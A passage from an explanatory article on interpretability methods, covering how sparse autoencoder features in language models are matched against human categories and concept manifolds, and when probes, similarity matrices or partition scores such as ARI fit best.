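This method lets each feature match the taxonomy at its own level, which no partition allows. But 90 features are only 0.7% of the SAE's features, and Olson and colleagues don't estimate how many perfect matches chance would produce. Small categories, such as ImageNet's two classes of whale, are easier to match. Coverage is also sensitive to outliers, as they acknowledge. A feature that responded to all 59 kinds of bird and one car would belong to a category covering most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its coverage could drop from 1 to about 0.06.

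### Concepts without natural boundaries

Some concepts don't form separate groups. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents days, years, colours and temperatures. The activations for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week formed a circle. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from one value towards another, the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

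Dividing such a concept into groups can produce a low score for a perfect representation. Suppose twelve features represent the months, and the network arranges them in the correct order around a circle. A clustering algorithm groups them into calendar quarters, starting with January to March, while the human categories are the seasons, starting with December to February. Each cluster shares two months with one season and one with the next, so the ARI is 0.19 even though the groupings differ only in where they divide the circle.

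Bhalla and colleagues found that each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature covers part of a manifold, with some overlap between features. When the manifold represented calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Clusters of these features could reflect how the SAE divided the manifold more than any boundary in the model.

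Features that cover different parts of one manifold may also point in different directions and rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts. Two measures based on firing separated them most clearly: how often one feature fires when another does, and the couplings in an Ising model, a statistical model that estimates the direct link between each pair of features. A strongly negative coupling can also be a sign that two features belong to the same concept, because they may cover different parts of it. The comparison used only nine features, but it may help explain why Li and colleagues' clusters based on direction agreed only weakly with those based on firing.

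### When to use a probe, a similarity matrix or a partition

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a human category from a network's activations. Each category has its own yes-or-no probe, so the activations for "Paris" can be labelled as related to cities, France and fashion, and those for "corgi" as both dog and animal. For continuous concepts such as years, a probe can predict a number instead. Probing is a better test than clustering of whether the network contains a particular distinction, provided the researcher checks the probe on new examples. It can't show that the distinction is prominent in the network's own structure, because the probe is trained on labels for that distinction.

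Comparing similarity matrices is better for graded concepts. The researcher records how similar people find each pair of items, measures how similar the network's representations of each pair are, and correlates the two sets of values. For the months, the rank correlation would be 1 if people judged similarity by distance in the calendar and the network spaced the months evenly. The human similarities can also come from a taxonomy, where robins are closer to sparrows than to dogs, and closer to dogs than to chairs.

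The correlation can be high even when the match fails at one level of the hierarchy. Suppose the human distance between two of the 16 animal and vehicle features is 1 within a category such as dogs, 2 between dogs and birds or between cars and boats, and 3 between animals and vehicles. A network that only separated animals from vehicles would have a correlation of 0.90 with these distances, although it couldn't tell a dog from a bird. Comparing the partitions level by level would reveal this failure. The usual significance test for a similarity matrix shuffles the items' names, and near-copies of a feature distort this test just as they distort z-Rand.

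A partition test is most useful for checking whether a network separates mutually exclusive categories without being given the labels. It can also check whether a network separates one continuous concept from another, although it fails within a single concept such as temperature, which has no natural groups. A feature for temperature is usually not a feature for colour, so a researcher could use the ARI to test whether features for days, colours and temperatures fall into separate clusters, then use similarity matrices to test whether each cluster has the right internal order.
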